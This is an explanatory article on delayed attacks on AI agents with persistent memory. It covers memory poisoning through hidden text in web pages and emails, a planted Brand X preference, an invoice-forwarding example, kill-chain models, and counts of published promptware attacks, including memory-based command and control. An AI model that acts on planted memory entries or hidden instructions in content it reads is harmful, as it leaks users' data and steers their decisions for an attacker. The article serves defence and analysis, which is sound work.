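# Delayed multi-stage attacks on AI agents with persistent memory and tools

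## How an agent's memory lets an attack wait

Some attacks on AI agents do nothing harmful at first. The attacker gets content into an agent's memory, files or document store, and days or weeks after the conversation ends, that content changes what the agent does in a different conversation. Researchers have studied such attacks under several names, including memory poisoning, sleeper attacks and stored prompt injection. The idea dates back at least to 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues noted in passing in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could persist across sessions by copying an injection into memory. Their example was an add-on that let ChatGPT save conversations. Memory has since become an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's help page for the Claude assistant, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, lists memory as on by default for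 free and individual paid plans.

An agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out tasks. A tool is a software function, such as one that reads email, edits a calendar or opens a web page. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next words. When a session (one conversation or task) ends, the program clears the context, so the next session starts without it.

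An agent that keeps nothing between sessions is fairly easy to reason about. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state forward, points out that the safety argument then covers only a single episode. A clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough, because nothing from the past can reach the model. This argument no longer holds when an agent keeps memory between sessions.

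### What survives the end of a session

Persistent memory is information an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. In consumer assistants, much of it is facts about the user and their preferences. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic describes the same behaviour for Claude. A user who deletes a suspicious conversation may therefore still have memories saved from it.

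A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that an agent searches for material to put in its context, such as a company's internal wiki. People usually add the documents and the agent only reads them, but sometimes the agent can write to a similar collection itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude a directory of files that it can write, change and later read on demand.

An attack can also wait in instruction and configuration files. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds of text that load at the start of every session. The user writes one kind, which holds coding standards and similar rules. The agent writes the other as notes to itself, and the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these. Anthropic describes both as context rather than enforced configuration, meaning that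 they shape the agent's behaviour but don't block anything.

Agents can also save procedures, often called "skills", which are sets of steps they load when a matching task comes up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this procedural memory from factual memory (preferences, policies, facts about the world) and experience memory (records of past tasks and how they turned out). It describes procedural memory as the higher-impact target because a procedure directly governs what the agent does next. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) adds scheduled jobs, which the computer's timer can start while the agent is idle.

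Stored information has no effect on a model until the program puts it into the context. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) centers on the distinction between what can survive a session and which part of it a given session loads. Loading can be unconditional, as with Claude Code's instruction files, or it can depend on a search, a file access or a tool call. An attacker who plants content in an always-loaded file needs no further step for it to reach the model, but content planted in a searchable store also has to come up in a search.

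### The write, retrieve and act cycle

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for the cycle. Let M be the memory store. The user's input U has two parts, a request q and any accompanying material d, such as a web page or an attached file. During the session a write function W looks at the input and the existing store and produces new entries:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

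In a later session the user makes a new request, U′. A retrieval function R selects entries from the store, and the model G answers from the request plus what R selected:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The material d enters through U in the first line and does not appear in the second. By the time the model produces y, the web page is no longer in the context, so it can affect the answer only through M′.

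The union sign is a simplification, because real stores do more than append. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compare five memory systems and leave the form of the write function open, since some systems extract facts, some merge entries and some link them into graphs. They count an attacker's text as stored if they later find an exact copy, a paraphrase or a fragment. A defence that searches the store for the original wording would miss the last two.

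Systems also differ in what does the writing. In one design the model itself calls a memory tool during the conversation. In another, a separate memory manager observes the exchange and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a manager which runs later leaves no chance to intervene on the fly, as the material has already gone in. Dash and colleagues sort writes by what sets them off:

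- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the agent's setup, such as "save relevant information";
- compaction, in which the system condenses a long history into a summary;
- the completion of a task that the agent then turns into a reusable procedure.

Only an explicit instruction fixes the wording of the entry. In the other cases the model's own judgement determines what the store will hold.

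For a false entry to do harm, the agent has to store it, the retrieval function has to return it, and the model has to act on it. As an invented example, suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, the agent stores the content in 50, a later search returns it in 40 of those, and the model acts on it in 20 of those 40. The storage rate is 50%, the retrieval rate among stored cases is 80%, and the action rate among retrieved cases is 50%. The end-to-end rate, over all attempts, is 20%. Published figures need careful reading because studies use different denominators. Pulipaka and colleagues, for instance, test the later steps separately from the first, so that they have enough trials to measure those steps even when a model rarely stores false memories.

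### Why reading a page can change the store

An attacker could use a web page to influence what goes into a user's memory, usually through indirect prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, written by someone other than its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction.

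A database can avoid this kind of mix-up by receiving the query and the user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Everything in the context, including the operator's rules, the user's request and the web page, forms one sequence of text from which the model predicts what comes next. Developers label each part with its source and train models to give some labels more weight than others. David C doubts that such measures can ever fully separate instructions from data, because they add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in.

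*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives experimental support for that doubt. The researchers trained a classifier on models' internal activations to detect which source label enclosed a piece of text, using identical text under every label so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening, style outweighed the label. The classifier scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user input. In the same paper, plain injections in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, so the separation often holds, but designers cannot rely on it.

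Memory makes the problem worse by obscuring the source of outside text. A web page arrives labeled as outside material, but once the agent writes a sentence from it into memory, that sentence usually comes back among the agent's own notes about the user. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from.

### A false preference, from page to purchase

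In a mild example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page leaves an assistant with the memory that "the user prefers Brand X drinks". This example can go through every stage of the cycle.

On Monday a user sends request q, asking an assistant to summarise d, an article about soft drinks. The article contains hidden text aimed at the assistant's memory, and the write step W adds a false preference for Brand X to the memory M. The user gets a decent summary and closes the conversation. On Wednesday the same user asks for help with a tax form. The retrieval step R doesn't return the preference because it is irrelevant to tax, but the entry remains in M. Two weeks later the user asks what to buy for a party. R returns the preference because it is relevant to this request, and the generation step G recommends Brand X. To the user this looks like good personalisation. The article is no longer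 in the context, and its publisher did not need to know in advance that the user would plan a party.

Companies have tried something close to this. Microsoft (2026) reported 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source or something similar. These prompts took a different route, through a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the assistant with the text already filled in as the user's own message, but the intended result in the memory store was the same.

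Planted content is attacker-chosen content stored where an agent will encounter it in a later session. In this example, it is the sentence about Brand X. The system may have summarised or reworded what the attacker wrote, but Xie and colleagues require only that the adversarial influence survives.

Dormancy is the period when planted content is stored but has not yet affected what the agent does. In the example, it lasts from Monday until the party request. Retrieving the content does not by itself end dormancy. If the assistant loaded every stored preference into every session, the Brand X entry would also have been in the context on Wednesday, but it would have stayed dormant because it had no effect on the tax form.

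The trigger is the later event or request that brings planted content into use. Here it is an innocent question from the user, and these attacks are hard to spot partly because nothing about the request is suspicious. Maloyan and Namiot also allow for triggers that come from the agent's own running loop or from an outside event such as a timer. Planted content can be triggered more than once. Yang and colleagues describe an email containing a false preference for forwarding invoices to some address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might leak every later one.

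Xie and colleagues compare the pattern to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which someone saves malicious code on a site and the code runs when a later visitor loads the page. In both attacks, what the attacker plants takes effect later, and the attacker can be absent when it does.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the assistant stores nothing from the drinks article but finds it again through a web search two weeks later, and the hidden text works on the second reading. This is two ordinary indirect prompt injections rather than a delayed attack, because the second would have failed if the article had vanished in the meantime. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks across sessions, builds in this check by keeping the original attack content out of the later session, so that only the agent's memory carries over.

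A copy of the article in a company's own retrieval corpus counts as memory because it outlives the original, though researchers disagree about such cases. Ding and colleagues exclude read-only document collections because the agent neither owns nor alters them. Xie and colleagues include retrieval stores, provided the content got there through normal operation and not through an attacker with direct access. The broader definition seems more useful for defence, because only the storage step depends on who filled the corpus, while retrieval and action work the same way.

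A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages that gradually talks a model out of its safety rules. Even if an early message takes effect much later, the attack falls outside the definition if it all happens in one session, because that message is still in the context. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) excludes this case by running its test over four isolated sessions: one to inject the instruction, two harmless ones, and one to trigger it. Without the isolation, the agent could read the instruction in its conversation history, which would make the case ordinary prompt injection over a long context. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) uses a looser notion and counts session history as a form of agent state, alongside memory and skills. However, it drops that category when the test moves to a fresh session, because the history does not carry over.

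Products are blurring the boundary between chat history and saved memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, and Claude can search old conversations on request. When such a feature is on, the agent can retrieve text from saved transcripts, so an injection in an old chat could come back even if the agent never saved a "memory" of it.

An honest but wrong memory is harder to tell apart from a planted one. A user may once have liked Brand X and since gone off it, or the assistant may have misread a joke. Ding and colleagues describe old summaries that override fresh evidence because they come up more strongly in a search. They also cite work on routine interactions that slowly widen what an agent will do without asking. No attacker chose any of this content, but the agent writes, retrieves and acts on it in the same way, and the entry in the store may match a planted one word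 for word. Only provenance, a record of where the entry came from and how it was written, could distinguish a false preference planted through a marketing page from one the user outgrew. Correcting or deleting the entry fixes the user's next shopping list in either case, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to work out whether an attack took place, or what else may have been planted through the same page.

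Like planted memory content, a backdoor in the model's weights waits for a trigger, and the word "sleeper" can refer to either. Maloyan and Namiot treat them as separate mechanisms because a backdoor enters during training and planted content enters while the agent is in use. Emptying the memory store distinguishes them, since it removes planted content such as the Brand X preference but not a backdoor.

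## The kill-chain idea and the argument for breaking one stage

A planted memory must be stored, retrieved and acted on to do harm, so a defender seems to have three chances to stop the attack, and one success should be enough. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, made the same kind of argument about break-ins to computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They called their model the intrusion kill chain.

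The term "kill chain" comes from US military targeting, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is called a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In Hutchins and colleagues' version, the intruder has to complete the steps and the defender tries to make one of them fail.

### Seven phases and what a defender can do at each

Hutchins and colleagues had a particular opponent in mind, the "advanced persistent threat", meaning a well-funded group that runs intrusion campaigns for years. Their typical intrusion starts with an email and a booby-trapped attachment. It has seven phases:

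1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses and researches targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, usually through the software flaw, though sometimes the intruder simply tricks the user.
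5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which lets the intruder stay.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the intruder runs, and the intruder can now operate the machine by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder copies data out, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

For each phase, the paper lists defences under six verbs from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The "destroy" column is empty. The rest of the table, in slightly plainer words, is as follows:

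| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line antivirus | Queuing | |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patching | Data execution prevention | | |
| Installation | Host intrusion detection | Confined file area | Antivirus | | |
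| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit (slows connections) | Redirected web addresses |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Limits on network capacity | Honeypot (decoy system) |

The exploitation row shows how the verbs differ. Monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit. Patching denies the exploit by removing the flaw it relies on. Data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running code in areas of memory meant for data, disrupts an exploit that has already started. Organisations can also use the table to find gaps and decide what to buy. The last phase has no entries under "deny" or "disrupt", which fits the paper's advice to move defences to earlier phases.

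Their central claim is that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary." Howard (2025), in *The Next Evolution for the Intrusion Kill Chain Prevention Strategy*, credits them with overturning the old saying that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. In the kill-chain view, the intruder has to succeed at every stage.

The evidence in the 2011 paper is a series of attempted intrusions at Lockheed Martin itself. On 3 March 2009, five people there received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The company's analysts caught it and recorded its details, including the sender, the installer and the server that the backdoor would contact. A second email came the next day from the same address with the same installer, and the defenders blocked it. On 23 March the intruders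 tried again with a new sender, new recipients and a "zero-day", an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. But they had reused the installer, the backdoor and an internet address from 4 March, and the defenders stopped this attempt too.

The company chose this single case and gives no count of the intrusions it missed. The case does show how the method can work against a new exploit if the intruder repeats something in another phase.

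### ATT&CK describes behaviour without an order

In 2013 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began a different kind of model called ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do, based mostly on public incident reports. MITRE released it publicly in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, according to its design document, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATT&CK*, a guide for security analysts, puts the number of tactics for business networks at 15.

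A tactic is the intruder's goal at some point in the attack, and a technique is a way of reaching it. For example, persistence is a tactic in which the intruder's goal is to remain in the system. One technique for this is to create a scheduled task that the computer runs automatically. Sub-techniques are narrower versions of a technique, and procedures are the exact ways a particular group carried out a technique.

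Tactics work as tags, and a technique can have several. For example, a scheduled task can help an intruder stay in a system and gain more permissions. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion, whereas the kill chain has ordered phases. MITRE considers the two models complementary. Strom and colleagues describe the kill chain as a more abstract model, useful for understanding an attacker's goals but poor at relating individual actions to particular defences.

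ATT&CK draws on real incidents, so an entry is usually good evidence that intruders have used a technique. It is much weaker evidence of how often they use it because, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, most incidents that organisations discover never become public. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also organises attacks into tactics and techniques.

### The argument in four premises

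Stage-based disruption means defending by blocking or detecting an attack at one or more of its stages. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. The attack must pass through identifiable stages.
2. Defenders can observe those stages.
3. There is enough time between stages to respond.
4. Blocking a stage ends the attack or makes it costly to resume, instead of diverting it to another route.

An attacker who can skip stages or try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. Suppose a hypothetical attack has to pass seven stages, and defenders have an independent 30% chance of stopping it at each one. The attacker gets through with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. If the attacker can skip three stages, this rises to 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the attacker has to pass all seven but makes ten attempts, and the defenders learn nothing between attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 −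 0.082)¹⁰, or about 58%.

### Skipped stages and insiders

The first premise is plausible for the intrusions Hutchins and colleagues studied. An outsider who wants files from a closed network has to get something across its boundary, establish a presence inside and then act from there.

The kill-chain model fits insider attacks less well because an employee already has the access that most of its stages are meant to gain. Patrick Reidy of the FBI said in 2013 that the model was "excellent" for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats", a remark quoted in Malone's 2016 security conference slides, *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*. The same is largely true of an outsider with a stolen password. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objects that the model concentrates on malware and the network's perimeter, when some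 intruders use remote access and no malware. The objection is fair, although Engel had a commercial interest in it as the founder of a company that analysed behaviour inside networks.

The fixed order of the phases is also a problem. Paul Pols developed a longer model, the Unified Kill Chain, in 2017. According to the abstract, which CISO2CISO reposted, his case studies show that attackers don't have to go through each phase of a fixed sequence.

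Advocates have mostly replied by changing the chain. Malone adds a second chain for movement inside the network and a third for tampering with the target system, so an insider attack starts later in the sequence. He also offers a spiral and a tree as alternatives to a straight line. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes ten phases for operations ranging from espionage to scams. It calls them modular because not every operator goes through all of them.

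These replies keep the idea of stages but weaken the premise from "every attack passes through all of these stages" to "every attack passes through some of them". The weaker premise is much easier to defend but less useful, because the defender now has to work out which stages a given attacker cannot avoid. Delayed attacks on agents seem easier for the defender in this respect, since planted content has to be stored and later retrieved, although retrieval is no obstacle for content in a file that is always loaded.

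### What defenders can see

The "detect" column has an entry for every phase, even weaponization, which takes place on the intruder's own computer but can leave traces in the files the target receives. In the 2009 case, the intruders encrypted the hidden files the same way in all three attempts. The analysts could also tell where the intruders had done some of their research, because the harmless PDF that the malicious attachment displayed was a copy of one on the conference organiser's website.

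Engel considers the first three phases irrelevant in practice because defenders cannot influence them. In *Cybersecurity in practice*, a study of the kill chain's history and use, Muller (2024) writes that defenders can first notice an attack within the network at exploitation, the fourth phase. This seems too pessimistic about delivery, since a mail filter or an alert employee can catch an attachment before anyone opens it. The objection is stronger for reconnaissance and weaponization, because the Lockheed Martin analysts learned about those phases only once they had the email. What they learned helped them against the next attempt.

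A harder problem is that many of an intruder's actions look normal. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn about a network, but technicians also run it when fixing problems, so an alert for every use would be excessive. Misuse of valid accounts is hard to detect for the same reason, and insiders use valid accounts by definition. Strom and colleagues call full coverage of ATT&CK unrealistic, and the catalogue's format allows for techniques that defenders may be unable to detect.

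Their answer is to record such actions without raising an alarm, so that analysts can consult the record when something else looks wrong. Hutchins and colleagues recommend a similar reconstruction. If analysts detect an intruder in one phase, they can assume the earlier phases succeeded and work backwards to find out how. If they block an attack early, they should still study the rest of it, because the blocked file may contain an exploit they have never seen.

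Even Howard, an enthusiast who devoted a book chapter to the strategy, calls it "really hard to deploy". An analyst may know that a group's malware communicates over ordinary web traffic and still not know what firewall rule to write. Howard expects language models to help by extracting the missing detail from incident reports, though the product he praises for this comes from a company he advises.

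Saving a user's preference is about as routine for an agent with memory as running ipconfig. Alerting on every write would be useless, but a record of each write and its source could be very important later.

### Time to respond

Malone's version of the third premise is that defenders succeed if they can detect and remove an intruder before the intruder reaches the objective. He estimates that, after the initial break-in, exploring the internal network takes one to two weeks or more, gaining high-level permissions takes one to three days, and moving into restricted areas takes about four hours. Studying the target system and building malware for it take between a week and three months each. The lowest figures for all his stages add up to about 24 days. These are a practitioner's estimates from simulated attacks, and the time that real intruders go unnoticed, called dwell time, varies.

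The stages also vary widely in length. Malone allows one second for the final step, in which the malware does its damage. Building the malware takes much longer, but it happens offline, where he lists no means of detection. Engel similarly objects that, in the original chain, the first six phases take relatively little time while the seventh can last months. CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?* adds that attackers often skip or combine the early steps, which leaves defenders less time to find them.

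Engel concludes that defenders who use the model should concentrate on the seventh phase, which takes up most of an attack. Malone likewise advises them to plan as if the intruder already had access to the internal network and any password. For attacks on language models, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends assuming initial access and breaking the chain at later steps.

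The premise matters less for some defences than for others. A filter that rejects an attachment needs no gap between stages because it acts during delivery, but detection followed by a human response does need one. In the 2009 case, the useful gaps were between attempts, one day and then 19 days, during which analysts could add what they had learned to their defences. The same distinction applies to memory. An agent can refuse a write immediately, but finding a bad entry afterwards depends on how long it stays dormant and whether someone has a reason to look.

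### What a blocked attacker does next

Hutchins and colleagues base the fourth premise on cost. Intruders reuse tools and servers because building everything afresh for each attempt would be uneconomical. They have to replace each item that defenders learn to recognise, and if defenders recognise something in every phase, they have to change every phase. Malone adds that a rational attacker gives up once an attack costs more than the target is worth.

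Attackers may instead find a way around the blocked stage. An attacker who can skip a phase avoids the defences placed there, and CrowdStrike warns that attackers may learn where defenders are looking because the model is so popular. Nimmo and Hutchins themselves describe several operations that survived disruption. After a takedown removed one Twitter persona of Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, the operators acquired existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced the new account. After Meta blocked web addresses belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites, its operators created hundreds more.

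Nimmo and Hutchins respond by making survival a separate phase, called "enabling longevity". Investigators can then compare an operation before and after a takedown, see what the operators had to change, and develop countermeasures. They are not entirely consistent about how much blocking one stage achieves. In one place Nimmo and Hutchins write "disrupt one tactic, and you can disrupt an entire operation", but in their summary they say more cautiously that breaking one link can disrupt at least part of an operation, and that comprehensive disruption requires breaking many links.

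The cautious version of the argument fits the 2009 evidence better. Defenders blocked the first email, but the intruders returned the next day. For the third attempt they used a zero-day, probably the most expensive part of the attack, yet kept an old installer and internet address that would presumably have been cheaper to change. The defenders seem to have benefited from the intruders' habits at least as much as from the effort and expense of starting again. Hutchins and colleagues allow for this, listing convenience, personal preference and ignorance as reasons for repetition, and they leave modelling intruders' costs to later research. An attacker who plants text in an agent's memory may need no installer or server, and rewording a web page is easy, so a defence that relies on recognising parts of an earlier attempt would have fewer repeated parts to detect.

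## A seven-stage chain for prompt-based attacks

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier and colleagues argue that attacks carried out through text alone still go through stages, much as malware does. They call the malicious text "promptware" and object to the usual term, prompt injection, because it makes a long operation sound like one simple flaw. Their chain includes a stage for planted memory, and they used it to score 36 published attacks. The chain can therefore be used to test the first premise of the kill-chain argument, that an attack must pass through identifiable stages.

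### The stages

The February 2026 version of the chain has seven:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context. The attacker can type it in directly or leave it in a web page, email or shared document that the model will read.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. This is jailbreaking, and the authors compare it to an intruder moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's.
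3. Reconnaissance: the model, following the text, reveals which tools, data and connected services it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text gets into the agent's long-term memory or into a collection that the agent searches.
5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the plan later.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, devices or applications.
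7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out private files or transferring money.

Lateral movement takes several different forms. An infected email assistant can copy the attacker's text into its outgoing messages. An assistant with wide permissions can go from reading a calendar to switching off someone's lights. The attacker's text can also travel through a company's workflow, for example from a customer's support ticket into the task list that a developer's coding agent reads.

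The damage at the last stage depends on which tools the agent has, how broad its permissions are, and whether a person has to approve its actions. If the target is a chatbot with no tools, the attack can only make it produce bad text.

### What changed from the 2011 chain

Hutchins and colleagues put reconnaissance first because their intruder researched the target before sending anything. In the promptware chain it comes third, because the model does the research for the attacker and can start only once the attacker's text is in its context. Schneier and colleagues point out that this step depends entirely on the victim model's ability to reason about its surroundings.

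The move could help defenders, because an agent that lists its own tools may leave a record in the operator's logs. But Schneier and colleagues found no countermeasures aimed at reconnaissance in the work they reviewed.

The new chain omits weaponization, since it happens on the attacker's side, and begins at about the old chain's delivery stage. This addresses much of Engel's complaint that defenders can't influence the earliest phases.

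Privilege escalation is a new stage, and the comparison with an administrator's account is loose, because a jailbroken model gains no permissions and only becomes willing to misuse those it has. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates two things the term can cover. "Alignment bypass" is a jailbreak, which overcomes a model's training to refuse, while "capability abuse" steers an agent into using permissions it already holds and is not a jailbreak.

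Planting a memory may not require a jailbreak. An agent with a memory tool is allowed to save preferences, and safety training gives it no reason to refuse to save a preference for Brand X. McHugh classes SpAIware, a published attack on ChatGPT's memory, as capability abuse. In their January version, Schneier and colleagues listed the same attack under privilege escalation, arguing that the text overrode the model's instructions. Whether SpAIware involved privilege escalation therefore depends on how broadly one defines that stage.

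The chain has no stage for evasion, but evasion techniques appear within other stages. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, compared 44 classification schemes, including this one. Under initial access, it found invisible characters, encodings and "delayed tool invocation", in which the model waits to act on an instruction until a later condition is met, such as the user's next harmless message. It also found delayed tool invocation among the labels for privilege escalation. Spreading evasion across stages makes sense, since an attacker may want to hide at every step. But delayed tool invocation is also the closest thing in the chain to a trigger, and it appears under two stages that come before persistence.

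### Persistence with and without retrieval

Schneier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence, and for delayed attacks this is probably the most useful part of their paper.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text sits in a store such as a mailbox, calendar or document collection, and it reaches the model only when a search returns it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in memory that the program loads into every later conversation, whatever the user asks. In the notation of Pulipaka and colleagues, R(U′, M′) contains the planted entry for some requests U′ in the first case and for all of them in the second. Xie and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between conditional and unconditional loading. The Brand X preference could be either type, depending on how the assistant handles stored preferences.

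Each kind is easier for the attacker at one step and harder at another. Anyone who can send an email can put text in a mailbox. The agent doesn't have to write anything, so a defence that inspects what the agent saves to memory would miss the attack. However, the attacker then depends on the user asking something that brings up the email. McHugh calls harmless-looking content that carries an instruction a "carrier", and a carrier that is never retrieved a "dud".

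With retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker has to get the agent, or its memory manager, to write an entry to memory. The agent may not do so, and the product may ask the user first. If the entry is written, it reaches the model without a search having to retrieve it. The countermeasures differ as a result. Schneier and colleagues pair separate search indexes with retrieval-dependent persistence, and user confirmation of writes with retrieval-independent persistence.

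The paper's January version classified seven attacks this way, five of which depended on retrieval. Seven cases are too few to show which kind is more common, but they show that "persistence" in this literature often means an email or a ticket in an ordinary inbox rather than an entry in an agent's memory.

In their essay, Schneier and colleagues write that a persistent attack "compromises the LLM application for good". This seems too strong for either kind of persistent attack, because a user can delete a saved memory, and an email that no search returns has no effect on the model.

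### From five stages to seven

In the January version of the paper, the chain had five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. The 10 February revision added reconnaissance and command and control, and extended the analysis from a few cases to 36.

The additions changed what counts as a complete attack. The January paper said several studies had already demonstrated the complete chain, mainly citing a malicious calendar invitation aimed at Google's assistant and an email worm that copied itself between assistants. Schneier and colleagues used the same two examples in their February essay and acknowledged that neither demonstrated reconnaissance or command and control, though they still called the worm an "end-to-end realization" of the chain. The calendar attack, which had covered all five original stages, now covered five of seven.

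Another case is a demonstration against Claude's computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a desktop. It has an entry in all five stage columns of the January table, but the February text describes it as a four-stage chain.

The new stages were worth adding because an attacker who can send new instructions to an infected agent is more dangerous, and the five-stage model had nowhere to record this ability. But if the number of stages in a known attack can change within a month, the stages depend partly on how the analyst divides the attack. Hutchins and colleagues also chose how to divide their chain, but several of their stages left separate evidence, such as a file, an installer or a connection to a server. In a prompt-based attack, a single piece of text that enters the context can override the model's instructions and contain a request for a list of tools, all in one reading.

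### Thirty-six published attacks

The February version covers 36 studies and incidents from 2023 to January 2026. Schneier and colleagues counted the stages in each:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
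| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 18 | 11 |

No attack reached six stages, let alone seven. The average is about 3.8.

The paper gives three different figures for attacks with four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 from adding up the table. All three can be true, since the first two are minimums, but readers can check only the 22. The 15 matches the count for 2025–2026 alone. The 21 equals the total number of cases of any length in that period, so it may be a slip. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

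Schneier and colleagues see a trend towards longer chains. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. The later rise, from 58% to 71%, is weak evidence that attacks are still getting longer, because the 2024 rate would have produced about 12 such attacks in the last period instead of 15. The jump after 2023 is more convincing, although the 2023 sample is small.

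Half of the cases involve persistence. It first appears in early 2024, and its share changes little after that, from 50% in 2024 to 57% in 2025–2026. The paper describes persistence and lateral movement as now standard components. That overstates how common lateral movement is, since 13 of the 21 most recent attacks did not include it.

Not all 18 cases with persistence are delayed attacks on agent memory. Damianakis and Psounis list the paper's labels for persistence, which include a code repository and a session as well as the two retrieval-based kinds. Persistence that lasts only one session ends before a delayed attack, in the sense used here, would begin.

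Only two attacks achieved command and control through prompts. In ZombAI (October 2024), memories stored in ChatGPT made it return to web pages where the attacker could update its instructions. In Reprompt (January 2026), Microsoft's Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server, but only within one session. Several other attackers gained remote control by getting an agent to run code that installed ordinary malware. Schneier and colleagues don't count these because the attackers used the model only to gain entry. The difference matters to defenders because ordinary malware uses the kinds of installers and servers that the 2011 methods were designed to find.

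### How far the sample represents attackers

The paper calls these 36 cases prominent studies and incidents. A few involved real thefts, but many are demonstrations that researchers carried out for publication. One security researcher, Johann Rehberger, is the source of at least ten of the attacks the paper cites. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote the two studies it uses as its main examples.

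Such a sample is good evidence of what was possible. If a researcher got a commercial assistant to store an instruction and follow it later, that product had the weakness at that time. One demonstration is enough to show this, no matter who carried it out or why.

The sample is much weaker evidence of what attackers usually do, and it is probably biased towards long chains. A researcher who gets an assistant to leak one email can make the result more impressive by adding persistence or self-replication, whereas a thief who gets the money in two stages has no reason to add a third. Attackers also have reasons to keep working methods secret, and most victims do not publish. ATT&CK has the same gap but better evidence, because it draws mostly on real intrusions.

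The trend over time has a similar problem. One person supplied more than a quarter of the cases, so that person's change of interest from leaking data to planting memories could look like a change in the threat. Some of the increase after 2023 also reflects changes in the products, because new memory features made it possible for attackers to persist there.

Damianakis and Psounis, writing in October 2026, are more careful on this point. They examined 13 disclosed incidents and describe the set as small and biased towards systems with connected tools. They also warn that frequencies in public attack datasets reflect what people chose to collect, not how common an attack is in the real world. The same warning applies to the promptware counts. Those counts also stop in January 2026, so they miss most of a year in which agents became far more capable.

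### Testing the stages on a planted preference

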